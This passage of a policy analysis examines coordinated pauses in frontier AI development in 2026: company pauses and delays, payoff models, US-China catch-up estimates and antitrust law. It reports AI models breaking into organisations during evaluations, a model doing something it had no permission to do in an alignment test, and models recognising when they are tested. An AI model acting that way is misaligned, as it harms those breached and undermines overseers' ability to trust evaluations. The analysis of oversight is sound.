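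This is the year's clearest case of an alignment evaluation working as a gate. Alignment is harder to test than capability, but a bad result is much easier to act on than a good one. This is because testers who see a model do something it had no permission to do know that it can happen, whereas good behavior might only mean that the model recognised the test.

Any better behavior in tests of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, would need careful interpretation, because that model is more aware of being tested.

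Shelving a release is also narrower than the individual pause in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. It keeps a model from customers but does not by itself stop the company from using the model internally or training others like it. If a model oversteps its authority, much of the danger may come from internal use.

### Anthropic's summer pause and November delay

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it announced on 30 July. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

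Halting the evaluations was understandable, since the tests had caused the harm. But a developer that stops testing for hacking ability may not notice when its model crosses a danger threshold, and this risk grows if training continues. Pausing training until testing can resume would be safer, but it would make every interruption in testing much more expensive.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes of pace a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

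Anthropic's second slowdown was more deliberate. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety before it began. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said the decision was not prompted by an incident or by a credible concern that one had occurred. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

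This puts the gate before pre-training, but the gate depends on the state of Anthropic's safeguards, including protection against theft of the weights, rather than on a forecast of the new model's capabilities. Anthropic has not announced a measurable standard for "satisfied", so if it starts in January, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the safeguards are ready or the company no longer wants to wait.

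In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that it can probably be made safe. He distinguishes pausing from slowing down, which he had argued for in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The distinction holds for Anthropic as a whole, because smaller-scale research continues, but for the next model a delay with no fixed end is much the same as a pause.

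Amodei considers six weeks substantial, since leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. If the 50% time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, as estimated earlier, it grows by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic may lose less ground, because it can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning.

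Anthropic's delay could lead to the sudden leap in ability that Alaga and Schuett feared might follow a pause, but the company has taken steps that could reduce this risk. It is assessing whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and the teams that run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

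These transfers are also some evidence that a pause can lead to more safety work, as Alaga and Schuett hoped. Anthropic says it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though it could have done much of that without a delay.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, safety work with the new model can begin as soon as the company approves it for internal use. The wait is therefore a limited gate on internal use, based on time as well as test results.

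Accounts of the pause in releases differ slightly. Scripps News describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today reports that Anthropic postponed some of its frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. In the months before the announcement, Anthropic had kept releasing new models, including updates to its most advanced ones.

Amodei described the delays as "costly", but investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for only 11 days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a new and volatile share is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer can announce a delay without its share price falling immediately, at least when the delay is short and its existing products remain on sale.

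### What triggered the pauses

Incidents caused most of the year's pauses, including OpenAI's restrictions in July, its September pause and Anthropic's summer slowdown. OpenAI's two-week pause and the hold on its largest run also followed an incident, although evidence about Astra contributed. Only the restrictions on Astra from 7 August came mainly from evidence of a dangerous capability, which is the trigger in Alaga and Schuett's scheme and in most safety frameworks. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of an alignment test, and Anthropic's November delay was a precaution.

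It is not entirely clear whether Anthropic paused as a precaution or in response to an evaluation. Amodei ruled out an incident as the cause, but METR had published its findings on the company's faster progress only a few weeks earlier, and they may have had some influence on the decision.

A coordinated scheme that responded only to failed capability tests would have missed most of these events. Adding incidents as a trigger would catch more of them, but an incident may be better evidence about a company's security than about its models. Two responses might therefore make sense. After a breach, the scheme could require all developers to suspend similar tests until they had checked their own containment, which might take days. A dangerous capability would lead to a longer pause on similar models.

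### Whether any rival had to stop

No developer had to stop because another's model had failed. When OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical, and when it later confirmed this, no developer's framework, including OpenAI's, required other companies to pause. Nor did any framework require them to pause in response to the Hugging Face breach, the September incident or GPT-6.1 Astra.

The closest thing to a coordinated pause came in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down. Anthropic announced the results of its review nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure may well have prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems, or to look faster. But by the time Anthropic disclosed its pause, it had found three break-ins by its own models. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have stopped anything if the review had found none.

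The incidents support one of Alaga and Schuett's main assumptions, that a dangerous ability in one company's model suggests that others have it too. KTVU lists break-ins that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google carried out during testing. Google's incidents took place in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, but the company disclosed them only on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. If Google knew about them at the time, a prompt warning could have given OpenAI several weeks to secure its own tests.

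## Getting rival developers to stop as well

The third step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme requires other developers to stop work on similar models when a model fails its evaluations. To do so, they must hear about the failure and be able to tell which of their own models it concerns. They also need a reason to stop, since they could get ahead by continuing while a rival is paused.

### Passing on the warning

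A developer can warn its rivals directly, which is quick and private. But competitors discussing a halt to their own work raises antitrust questions, and the rivals might suspect the developer of exaggerating. A public announcement also reaches companies outside any agreement, as OpenAI's August warning about Astra did, but it tells criminals and spies which model is worth stealing.

A third party, such as a mutual auditor, can check the result and remove trade secrets before passing it on. It can also cause delay if its staff are slow or want to be certain first. In one sensible sequence, the developer would alert the third party within a day, the third party would warn the other developers, and the public would hear once those developers had restricted the models concerned.

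In the earlier example, developer A's model scores too high on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. B and C could do little if told only that a model had "failed a safety test". They would need to know which ability the model showed, which test it failed and how the testers brought the ability out. They would also need a rough description of the model to decide which of their own models resemble it.

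Some of these details are sensitive. If A traced the ability to a set of virology papers, B would want to know so that it could check its own training data, but a careless company could use the same information to build a model better at virology. The third party could reduce this risk by testing B's model and telling B only the result.

A developer whose model fails a test for a dangerous capability could warn its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary information-sharing agreement of March 2025. The Forum said the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", and the failed test would fit the last category. But the six members that Felstead listed in 2025 did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

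### Which models count as similar

Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to measure similarity between models but don't choose one. Any of them would stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

| Measure | How it could stop too many models | How it could stop too few |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | An old, inefficient model may have used as much compute as the failed one and still be much weaker | A newer model can reach the same ability with less compute |
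| Architecture | Nearly all frontier language models are transformers | Developers could point to small design differences and claim that their models are unlike the failed one |
| Training data | Developers train on much of the same public web text | A model can pick up the same ability from other documents, or from text that the failed model wrote |
| General test scores | Two models with equal overall scores can differ greatly in biology | A specialised model can score poorly overall and still be dangerous in one field |
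| The test that the first model failed | False alarms | The test can miss an ability, and nobody can run it on a model that does not exist yet |

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but it quickly becomes a less accurate guide to ability as training methods improve. Suppose A's failed model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the rule covers any model that took at least half as many, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as assumed earlier. The rule would cover a model that B trained two years before A's with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, even though it would be only about as capable as one trained alongside A's with 0.6 × 10²⁶. It would not cover a model that C trained a year after A's with 1.5 × 10²⁶, which would be slightly more capable than A's.

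When a model fails a test, running the same test on rivals' models is the most direct way to tell which of them should also be paused, but testing takes time, and people may be using those models in the meantime. A scheme could therefore have developers first pause every model roughly comparable to the one that failed, then restart those that pass the same test.

Suppose five rivals have comparable models, and each pauses only until its own model passes a one-week test. If one model fails, and testing and repairing it takes six weeks in all, the rivals would lose 10 weeks of work between them, compared with 30 if everyone waited for the repairs. This approach seems much fairer to companies whose models are safe, and it would probably make them more willing to join. It doesn't settle what to do about a model that a rival is about to train. Compute and data are the main guides in that case.

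### Why a rival might keep going

Even a clear warning may not persuade a rival to stop. The invented numbers in the table below show how much each of two developers values each outcome.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If developer B pauses, developer A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

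A penalty can change the outcome. Suppose a developer that continues has probability p of being caught and paying a penalty F. Continuing is worth 4 − pF if the other developer pauses and 1 − pF if it does not. Pausing is better in the first case if 4 − pF < 3, and in the second if 1 − pF < 0. Both conditions simplify to pF > 1.

If the chance of detection is 80%, a penalty slightly above 1.25 is enough. If it is 20%, the penalty has to exceed 5, which is more than a developer could gain by continuing alone. Better detection therefore allows smaller penalties, which developers would be more willing to agree to.

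*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyses the same kind of choice more generally. It lists five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: trusting each other more, gaining more when all cooperate, losing less when the others do not reciprocate, gaining less by taking advantage of the others, and losing more when nobody cooperates.

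Trust alone gives A no reason to pause under the payoffs in the table above. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will pause. Pausing is worth 3q to A, and continuing is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1. Continuing is therefore always worth 1 more, even if A is certain that B will pause. But suppose a developer that continues alone gets only 2, perhaps because customers avoid it or because a disaster would ruin it too. Continuing is then worth 1 + q, and A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. Trust can matter a great deal, but only after the payoffs change.

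Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are closely matched. They draw on a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team takes more risk when it has a close competitor, and still more when the teams are hostile, because losing to an enemy is worse. Both conditions seem to apply to the leading American developers, which are rarely more than a few months apart.

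Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model poses a problem for a scheme built on warnings, because they found that the danger could increase when teams knew more about each other's capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a slower pace is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

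The difference comes largely from timing. Teams in the 2016 model choose their level of safety once, so what they learn about a rival can only affect how much risk they accept. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can change speed at any moment, so each can respond when the other speeds up. A coordinated pause is closer to the second model if developers learn about failures quickly.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that companies interested only in profit might slow down without a penalty. A disaster in their model would end both companies' profits, and it becomes more likely as the most capable model moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. Racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study when the risk is low, and the slower pace is the only one when it is high. At risk levels in between, either can happen, so a company's choice depends on what it expects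 its rival to do.

This is encouraging, but the slower pace in the model is not quite a coordinated pause, because only the leader stops. A company that is behind carries on until it catches up. That does no harm in the model, where only the most capable system creates risk. In reality, a second company with a dangerous system adds risk, because thieves could steal that system and users could misuse it too.

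Fear of falling behind may also influence developers more than calculations of risk do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought larger immediate rewards but added to the participant's own risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers attributed unsafe choices partly to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not to appetite for risk alone. The experiment is simplified, and the risk fell on the individual instead of on everyone, but it suggests that a pause should reassure each developer early that the others have stopped.

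Some researchers doubt that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. On this view, the payoff of 4 for continuing alone is too high, because the rival is unlikely to stay paused for long.

### Developers' offers to slow down together

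By late 2026, the leaders of several companies had said they would welcome a slower pace if others joined them. Anthropic said that year that it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did so. In its safety framework, it similarly promises to match its competitors' level of safety if they have all contained the risk.

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not promise to slow down themselves. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor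 is willing to stop unilaterally".

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

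Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step is the closest to a coordinated pause, and Anthropic did not promise to take it alone. Amodei also said that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

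The replies came quickly. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators. The next day he added that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed outside auditors but warned against leaving control to a handful of companies.

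Only the promises about evaluators committed anyone to anything specific. No chief executive said that his company would stop if a rival's model failed a test. Conditional offers are also weak because if A will slow down when B does, and B will slow down when A does, both can keep their word by continuing at full speed. Someone has to signal both to pause at the same time. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the auditor's notice would be that signal, but the 2026 offers contain nothing similar.

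The statements may still have some value because, in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

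### Pauses called for competitive reasons

Alaga and Schuett fear that a developer might trigger a pause to hold its rivals back or to catch up with them. Critics raised a similar suspicion about Amodei's proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that costly rules would favour established companies over newcomers. It also reported that Anthropic was paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. If an evaluator with such a contract could also stop Anthropic's competitors, those competitors would have reason to doubt its impartiality.

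A developer that triggers a pause has to stop too, which makes a false alarm expensive for it. But a pause may cost some developers far more than others. If it costs the leader $500 million a week and a smaller rival $10 million, the rival can afford to trigger one almost casually. A rich company could also have the advantage, since it could survive a long pause that would ruin a start-up.

The definition of similarity affects who benefits from a pause. A narrow definition stops only the leaders, so companies behind them can catch up, while a broad one stops everyone and preserves the leader's advantage. Developers would probably argue for whichever definition suited their position at the time.

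Independent testing would prevent the crudest abuse, falsely claiming to have found a danger. A more determined company could fine-tune one of its models on weapons data until it failed the test. That model would really be dangerous, but its failure would be little evidence that other companies' models were. Before warning rivals, the auditor could check whether the ability had appeared during ordinary training. Letting rivals restart as soon as their own models passed the test would also help, because the company would have to accept a long pause itself to delay them by perhaps a week.

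A company's warning can be true even if its motive is selfish. If a weaker company's model can help someone build a biological weapon, the leaders' models may well be able to do so too, and the public would want the leaders to stop regardless of what the weaker company hoped to gain.

### Developers outside the agreement

Penalties apply only to the companies that accept them. In the payoff table, a member that faces a large enough penalty will pause even when its rival continues, and gets 0. A rival outside the agreement faces no penalty and gets 4. Developers would foresee this, so they have good reason not to sign until their closest rivals do. Amodei prefers regulation partly because it would also cover American companies that refused to cooperate.

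Open-weight developers are the hardest case because nobody can withdraw their models after release. Suppose one of them is outside the agreement and four months behind the model that failed its evaluation. A pause by the leaders might then do little or nothing to delay an unrestricted model with the same ability. The leaders would still have about four months to warn governments and help people defend themselves, for instance by repairing software flaws that the model could exploit.

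To be useful, however, an agreement mainly needs the developers close to the frontier, and there may be few of them. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argued in 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. Companies behind the frontier also learn from the leaders' published research and from using their models. If the leaders stop, these companies will have less to copy and will probably slow down as well.

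### Whether China would overtake a paused leader

Governments raise the same objection about other countries. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and protect American dominance. Shortly after the essay appeared, an agreement between the two governments therefore looked unlikely, so it matters how much the United States would risk by pausing first.

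*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and initially provides 81% of the follower's progress. When the leader stops, the follower slows as it gets closer because it has less left to copy. It takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

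In a simpler version, where neither country's research speeds up, the catch-up time divided by the original lag is

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. If diffusion contributes almost nothing, the result is close to 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months. If diffusion contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, the result is 2.

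The follower slows down mostly towards the end of its catch-up. In the simpler version, with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a leader that paused for six weeks would lose about 23% of the gap, compared with 25% if the follower did not slow down. After a six-month pause, the leader would still have about 31% of the gap instead of none. If the leader then returned to its previous speed, the gap would gradually widen again. This suggests that the loss from pauses as short as those of 2026 would be limited and partly temporary.

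But Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had proposed both the lag and the catch-up time, and worked out how much diffusion they would imply. Gan did not estimate the figure from evidence about China. A follower that relied entirely on its own research and had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The reassuring result therefore depends on Gan's assumption that Chinese developers advance mainly by copying.

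Slowing down without stopping can also backfire. In Gan's example, a cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it delays the leader at the most dangerous stage and lets the unrestrained follower draw level. (These are outputs of a pessimistic scenario, not forecasts.)

A pause that both countries joined could last longer. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while the one that waits gets 0.6. If the waiting country detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Successful cheating therefore gains 0.7 over pausing, but being caught lowers the cheating country's payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to remove the expected gain. The pF rule uses the same reasoning, but here the penalty is a renewed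 race.

Inspectors have to find the cheating before the follower overtakes the leader, and the later the cheating starts, the less time they have. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret programme would need 12 months to catch up if it began on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two. Faster detection costs more, and after 18.9 months it would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

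| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
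| The follower has equal compute and relies on its own research | Cooperation never starts |

The figure of 18.9 months is therefore an illustration, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and assumed that overtaking the paused leader would be decisive in itself. In the example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only building that AI first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

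## Antitrust law and agreements to pause

Developers that agree to pause together may break competition law. In the United States, the main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. No court has yet decided how it applies to a pause in AI development. That may change, because four consumers have sued over the public calls to slow down in September 2026.

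### What Section 1 forbids

A company breaks Section 1 of the Sherman Act only if it makes an agreement with another company that unreasonably restrains trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. They apply the per se rule to a few kinds of agreement, which are illegal whatever their purpose or results. These include price fixing, the standard example, and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to limit the production, development or availability of what they sell.

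A coordinated pause looks a lot like an output restriction. When developer A's model fails a test, B and C stop training and releasing similar models because they have promised to, and their customers get less than competition would have given. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

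A pause could save developers money. Training runs are very expensive, and companies pay for them partly because their rivals do. If everyone stopped at once, each could save the money without losing its position. This would weaken a defense developers might offer, that cartels cut output to raise profits whereas a pause would cost them billions. A court might find it hard to tell whether developers had paused to save money or out of concern for safety.

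The choice between the two rules could easily decide a case. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such deals, warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement once a court treats it as a naked output restriction. The firm adds that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

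The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce antitrust law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and customers can also sue, and customers can claim three times their losses. If a pause made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less for six months, each subscriber would lose $6. With 50 million subscribers, the losses would total $300 million, and the companies could owe $900 million.

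### Whether safety can be a defence

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down an agreement among American universities that limited how many of their football games appeared on television. The Court said it would ordinarily condemn an output limit per se, but it judged this one under the rule of reason because teams cannot sell a competition unless they agree on certain things, such as the size of the field.

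AI developers would struggle to use the same argument, since they already sell frontier models without any agreement between them. But as Felstead notes, the Court also recognised that judges may decline to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar types of arrangement. That reasoning fits a pause triggered by an independent safety test much better.

Developers could lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A company may argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. The main argument for a coordinated pause is that competition makes developers take too many risks, which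 resembles the defence the Court rejected.

AI developers defending an agreement to pause would have to explain how it helps competition. They might say that customers cannot judge a model's safety for themselves, or that one disaster could destroy demand for everyone's products. The first argument supports testing and publishing results more than it supports pausing. The second supports a pause more directly, though a court might consider it too speculative.

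The test that triggers a pause could help developers defend their agreement. In the engineers' case, the Court objected that the ban on competitive bidding covered simple projects as well as complicated ones. A pause that starts only after a failed test, and ends for each developer as soon as its own model passes, is much narrower than a general moratorium. A broad definition of "similar" models would weaken this argument, because the pause would then cover many models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

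Felstead thinks a court might also be more lenient because the potential harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court to test that argument.

### How the four versions compare

Felstead has applied these rules to each version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

| Version | Have competitors made an agreement? | Antitrust risk |
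|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | No, provided each developer decides alone | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Yes, in a contract | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Arguably, through their separate contracts with the auditor | Uncertain, with a reasonable case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | No, they are obeying the law | None |

Under voluntary pausing, developer B can read about developer A's failed test and withdraw a similar model without violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if it hopes that developer C will do the same. If B's chief executive first calls C's and they decide together that both companies will pause, they have made an agreement, even if nobody has signed anything.

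A pausing agreement carries the most antitrust risk because the contract itself commits competitors to supply less. Courts might consider its safety purpose, but only if they first decided not to apply the per se rule.

The mutual auditor version is easier to defend, since each developer signs only with the auditor. Felstead warns that it may still work like an agreement between competitors, because a failure at one company stops another's product. American courts can infer an agreement between rivals from their separate contracts with a shared partner, if each joined on the understanding that the others would. Alaga and Schuett think developers might join only if their main competitors did, and a plaintiff would probably use that against the developers.

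An independent auditor applying objective tests would strengthen the argument for the rule of reason. Felstead also suggests exploring whether the auditor could count as a standards organisation, since Congress has guaranteed that the rule of reason applies to those bodies when they develop standards. An auditor that depended on one participant for much of its income, or had wide discretion to decide which models were similar, would be harder to defend.

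A legal requirement to pause avoids the antitrust problem because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. This holds only for what the law requires. If a regulator merely asked two developers to pause, each could safely agree on its own, but they would risk violating antitrust law if they decided together how to respond.

The features that make a pause effective also make an agreement easy to prove. A contract records the commitment, a notification shows the parties carrying it out, and a penalty shows that they meant it to be binding. Developers could reduce the legal risk by dropping the penalty and the monitoring. But without a penalty, both developers in the earlier payoff table do better by continuing development.

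### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

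Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The replies all came the same day, and Musk's came about an hour after the essay. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement on pacing, signed by senior employees of several developers, as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a line quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their argument closely follows the reasoning in the engineers' case.

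SpaceXAI has responded by seeking to separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration, where a private arbitrator would decide it instead of the court. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs urged the judge on 27 October to refuse. This dispute is about who should hear the claims and does not address whether the companies made an agreement. The case was still undecided on 19 November, according to Legal 500.

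The plaintiffs' main difficulty is likely to be *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint has to contain facts that make an actual agreement plausible. Similar behaviour was not enough, because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out.

The September replies are more than parallel conduct, since the chief executives were publicly responding to one another. But they settled very little beyond access for evaluators. Nobody said how much his company would slow down, when it would start or what would happen if it didn't. Musk's "Dario is right" could mean that he accepted a deal, or only that he liked the essay. This vagueness made the statements nearly useless for coordinating a pause, but it may also protect the companies in court.

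Private discussions could matter more. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, says the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development. If the case gets far enough that the companies have to hand over documents, the plaintiffs could check whether that was true.

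The July statement seems to be weaker evidence. It was a request for the US government to act, and American law generally protects companies that lobby together, even for rules that would restrict competition. Anthropic's delay in November might look like the company carrying out an agreement, but the plaintiffs say a developer is allowed to delay its own model.

The FTC, unlike private plaintiffs, can act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, which had used a call with investors to signal to a rival that it wanted to end a price war. Amodei's public essay proposing a slower pace somewhat resembles this, though he was also asking governments to get involved.

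### Whether developers need an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman saw no need to wait for a waiver, and Lehane said OpenAI's talks with its rivals did not need to wait for one either.

Altman and Lehane may disagree with Amodei less than it seems, since they were talking about cooperation on safety, while Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate their pace. The request may since have grown beyond a narrow waiver. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let the companies coordinate a slowdown.

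Former antitrust enforcers mostly think safety work needs no exemption. Legal 500 attributes this view to Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, and Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Kanter also argued that companies can make safe products without coordinating.

According to Legal 500, the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and sharing information about threats lawful under the rule of reason. But the firm thinks the same rule is a weak defense for an agreement to slow innovation, because a pact between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits.

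This distinction seems right, and it divides Alaga and Schuett's scheme in two. Developers can probably test models together and warn each other of a dangerous result, as long as they leave release dates and business plans out of the warning. The promise to stop after a warning is the difficult part. A cautious scheme could omit it and let each developer decide alone whether to pause, but that would be close to voluntary pausing.

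Serving officials are wary of an exemption too. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, as Huamani reports.

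Smaller competitors have their own reasons to object. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not make the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model may reach the market.

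There is a serious risk that the leading developers would set a danger threshold that favors them, since they could choose tests that suit their own models or safeguards that only a rich company could afford. This is a good argument for having outsiders set the threshold. It is a weaker argument against pausing at all, because a pause that covers only the most advanced models would restrict the leaders more than companies well behind them.

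### Ways to make a pause lawful

The quickest option is new guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. Their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, published in 2000, created "safety zones" for low-risk arrangements. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another covered research collaborations that faced at least three independent rivals. A coordinated pause would probably fall outside both, because it is meant to include all the leading developers.

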